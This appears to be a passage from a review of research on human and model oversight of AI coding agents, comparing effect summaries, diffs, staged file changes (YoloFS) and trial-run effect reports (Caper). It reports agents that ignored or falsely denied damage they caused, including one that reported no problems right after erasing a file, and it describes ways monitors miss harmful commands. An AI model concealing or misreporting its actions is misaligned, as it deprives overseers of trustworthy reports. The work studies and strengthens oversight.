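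| | Ordinary record | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
| Mean time when people caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Mean confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants found errors faster with the new display, but they didn't find more of them. Judging from the published averages, they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small gain in accuracy came from participants no longer rejecting correct answers.

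The rise in confidence is more worrying because a confident reviewer is less likely to check again. But the evidence for it is only 11 wrong acceptances with each display, and the 95% interval for the rise barely excludes no difference.

One likely reason is that the new display put a green tick beside every requirement the agent had met according to its own record, so the tick was wrong whenever the record was. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the consequence display than with the log, but the statements in the consequence display were always correct.

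### Who writes the summary

An agent can leave something important out of a summary because it didn't notice it or didn't think it mattered. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined how agents reacted in reports of damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the cases where the reaction was clear, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. It acknowledged the harm in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One agent reported no problems right after erasing a file.

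People often have little reason to doubt such an account. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The cart contained only two, but a participant read the log and believed it.

Software can instead compute a summary from the action about to run. If the agent wants to send a file, the software can copy the file's name and the recipient from the request. It doesn't select which recipients to include, so it can't omit one for the reasons an agent might. Hossain and colleagues also recommend checking again if the request changes after the person reviews it, so that the approval applies to the action that runs.

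A computed summary can still be incomplete, because it contains only what the software recorded. The monitor behind the consequence display recognised 107 of 120 violations in scripted tests. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six. It recognised 69 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, but only 51 when parts of the record were missing.

Reviewers may trust a clear statement of an action's consequence more than they should. Hossain and colleagues therefore want summaries to show gaps in the evidence and link every claim to its source, but they haven't tested whether people notice a wrong summary. The experiment on the HAT-Lab platform gives some reason for concern, because people who missed an attack despite reminders or alerts often trusted the assistant more afterwards.

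The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. In tests with two agents, blocking reduced the runs in which a harmful action went ahead from 52 to 6 of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. By comparison, people who saw the consequence display approved 24% of harmful requests. The cases were different, but the gap suggests that a person adds little where the monitor already has a clear answer. Hossain and colleagues would have people review the cases in which the monitor lacks evidence.

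### Diffs

A diff shows how the text of a file changes. The dense `sed` command quoted earlier, which replaced "colour" with "color" in a file outside the current folder, might produce this one:

```
../notes
- The colour of the button is blue.
+ The color of the button is blue.
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. A reader can check the result without knowing what `sed`, `set -e` or `|| true` means. The diff would also show any unintended changes.

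Diffs are less useful for effects other than edits to text files. A diff of changed files doesn't show that a command read a password or sent data to a server, and line-by-line comparison doesn't work for compiled programs or most databases.

A clear diff also doesn't make people look for harm. The reviewers in Braz and colleagues' study had the relevant lines on screen, but many still needed a reminder to consider security.

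Some evidence suggests that layout helps. In *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026), ten researchers and developers reviewed cases from coding projects in three text layouts. The first presented separate pieces of source material, the second organised the same facts with cross-links, and the third added the connections between them. Participants judged 18 of 20 cases correctly with the first layout and all 20 with each of the others. The two-case difference could be due to chance, and scores were already so high with the first layout that there was little room for improvement.

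People may also get used to approving diffs. *Habituation at the Gate* found rising approval rates and checked whether better code could explain them by looking at reviewers who had dealt with several agents. These reviewers' approval rates rose by similar amounts for Codex (9.4 percentage points), Copilot (9.8) and Devin (8.7). The rate for Cursor fell by 10.3 points, but that figure comes from only ten reviewers.

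The similar increases suggest that the reviewers changed, rather than any one agent. But all three agents could have improved over the same period, and the sample is too small to rule this out. If habituation caused the increases, replacing commands with diffs wouldn't solve the problem by itself. Reducing the number of decisions might help more.

### Reviewing changes before they become permanent

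YoloFS, the file system from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, lets an agent work without asking about every command and stages its changes, which means holding them back until the user has reviewed them. When the agent edits or deletes a file, YoloFS records the change separately and leaves the original alone. The agent sees the files as if the change had already happened, so it can continue working.

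After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to an earlier state if something looks wrong. At the end of the session, the user sees the combined changes and can accept them, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't accept its own changes.

Nobody can undo an agent's reading of a secret, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent's command opens a file they haven't yet made a rule about, such as a private key in the home folder. The question names the file and the operation, so the user can answer it without understanding the command. Their answer applies to that file whichever program tries to open it.

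The researchers tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. In one, a program that supposedly tidied the code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it accepted the damage as part of the job, and the changes were held for the user to review.

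Those three show what kind of review a person would have to do. In one project, a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude saw the deletion but considered it normal for that kind of script. To prevent the damage, a user would have had to disagree with Claude about a change that seemed to fit the task. Nobody tested whether users would do this, so the experiment shows only that YoloFS preserved their chance to prevent the damage.

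On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed an average of 0.4 answers from the user per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it. It succeeded in 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. Codex also needed 0.4 answers per task, because its sandbox already allows most commands inside the project.

A single review at the end interrupts users less, but it gives them more to read at once and more work to lose if they reject the result. Salerno and colleagues mention an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm an agent's work at intermediate points rather than only at the end. They also recommend that permission systems show more clearly which actions the user can reverse. This would help people focus on actions like sending a message, which can't be undone by staging.

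### Running the command before deciding

Caper, by Wu, Chen and colleagues, goes further by running each command before a separate reviewer decides whether to allow it. The agent works in a container, an isolated environment without network access. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the container and runs the command there. It records which files the command opens or changes and which connections it attempts, and temporarily withholds the output from the agent.

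The raw recording is usually far too long to read, so Caper turns it into an effect report. The report lists lasting changes to files (with short diffs for small text files), attempted connections, output and any reading of protected files. It also shows whether the command finished and how many events it omits. On one set of tasks, the median report was 0.9 KB, compared with 62.5 KB for the recording.

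The report on `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, the script with the misleading name, listed the secrets the script had read and its attempts to connect to the internet.

A language model then compares the effects with the user's task. If it allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent, so the command doesn't need to run again. If it blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. In one test, a deployment tool also replaced the contents of a source file with a comment. Caper blocked the command, and the agent then copied the files itself and left the source code intact.

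Wu, Chen and colleagues compared Caper with six other systems on two sets of tests. The first, SABER, contains 682 ordinary development requests that cause harm if the agent carries them out carelessly. The second contains 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each of these is paired with a harmless task that has the same files, request and command but different tool code.

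| | Harmful outcomes on SABER | Harmful outcomes with hidden damage | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode had the lowest rate of the six rivals on SABER, and YoloFS had the lowest on the tasks with hidden damage. The differences from Caper are too large to be due to chance, but neither rival ran quite as it would in normal use. Auto mode used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, and YoloFS ran without a user to answer questions about secret files or review the changes at the end. The 35.3% for YoloFS is the share of tasks in which a user would have had to find the damage in that final review.

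The researchers also corrected SABER's scoring rules, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Caper did best under the original rules too, at 9.0%, compared with at least 16.0% for the others.

The 1.0% false-block rate represents one blocked twin out of 102, and it applies only to that set. On SABER, Caper blocked at least one command in 79% of the tasks. Many of those blocks were justified, since every SABER task contains a danger. But Caper also lowered the share of tasks the agent completed safely, from 57.4% when every command ran without approval to 48.6%.

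### Predicted effects and observed effects

The twins make it possible to test whether the effect report itself caused the improvement. Wu, Chen and colleagues gave the same reviewing model different information about the same tasks:

| What the reviewing model saw | Harmful outcomes | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
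| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without diffs | 13.7% | 2.9% |

A model made the predictions by reading the command and the files it referred to before anything ran, much like a very thorough explanation. The predictions prevented slightly more harm than the effect report did, but the reviewer still blocked most of the harmless twins. When the tool was a compiled program, which the model couldn't read, the reviewer blocked every twin. Observing the effects removed the uncertainty that had led the reviewer to refuse.

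The diffs mattered when a tool overwrote a file. Without them, harmful outcomes in these tasks rose from 3 of 51 to 10 of 51, while those in the deletion tasks hardly changed. A report can show a deletion by naming the file, but reviewers can't judge an overwrite from a change in file size alone, because the file might have changed for a good reason.

A reviewer given the effect report did better when it saw the command without the conversation than when it read both. Without the conversation, it let harm through in 1.0% of the tasks and blocked no twins. The damage in these tasks was probably obvious from the command and the report. For other actions, such as deleting a branch, the reviewer has to know what the user asked for.

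### Whether people would benefit from effect reports

Caper's reviewer is a language model, so any benefit to people is inferred. The logical part of the argument also applies to people, because an effect report can help any reviewer tell apart two commands that look the same.

It is less certain that people would use that chance. A weaker model tested on the same tasks also blocked far fewer harmless twins when it had the effect report (4.9% instead of 53.9%), but harmful outcomes rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The model apparently approved actions more readily without getting better at recognising damage. A person who trusts the report but only glances at it could do the same.

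Experiments with people are somewhat encouraging. Users of ShellVis valued seeing a command's effects, and Lit and colleagues' participants recognised most malware when they could watch what it did. But those participants also rejected many harmless programs, whereas Caper's model blocked hardly any of the twins.

An effect report such as "Deletes `src/`" would also be easier to understand than the chain of scripts that leads to the deletion. However, users would still have to read it, and if a report appeared with every command, they could ignore it as easily as the command itself. Effect reports would probably help most if the software showed them only for commands with unusual effects.

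Researchers could repeat the twin tests with human reviewers. They could show some reviewers only the command and others the command with its effect report, then compare the two groups' catch rates and false-block rates.

### What a trial run can't undo or foresee

Restoring a snapshot undoes changes to the container's files, but it can't recall a sent email or restore rows in a database on another machine. Caper therefore runs commands with the network off, and its report shows any attempted connection and its destination before any data leaves.

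Cutting off the network can change what a command does. For example, an install command may fail at once, so the reviewer never sees what the downloaded code would have done. Wu, Chen and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a recorder that returns placeholder responses, but these can't show what the real server would have sent. Allowing connections to approved servers, such as those that supply software packages, would solve part of this problem.

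A single run also shows only how a command behaves under one set of conditions. A script may behave differently on another date or in another folder, and a command can set up a task that runs later. Several commands that look harmless can together make a harmful change. Neither set of tests included attackers who had adapted to Caper.

For these reasons, Wu, Chen and colleagues tell the reviewing model not to treat the lack of a recorded connection as proof that a command is safe. People would need the same warning, because "no network activity" could otherwise look like a guarantee when the command had just stopped early.
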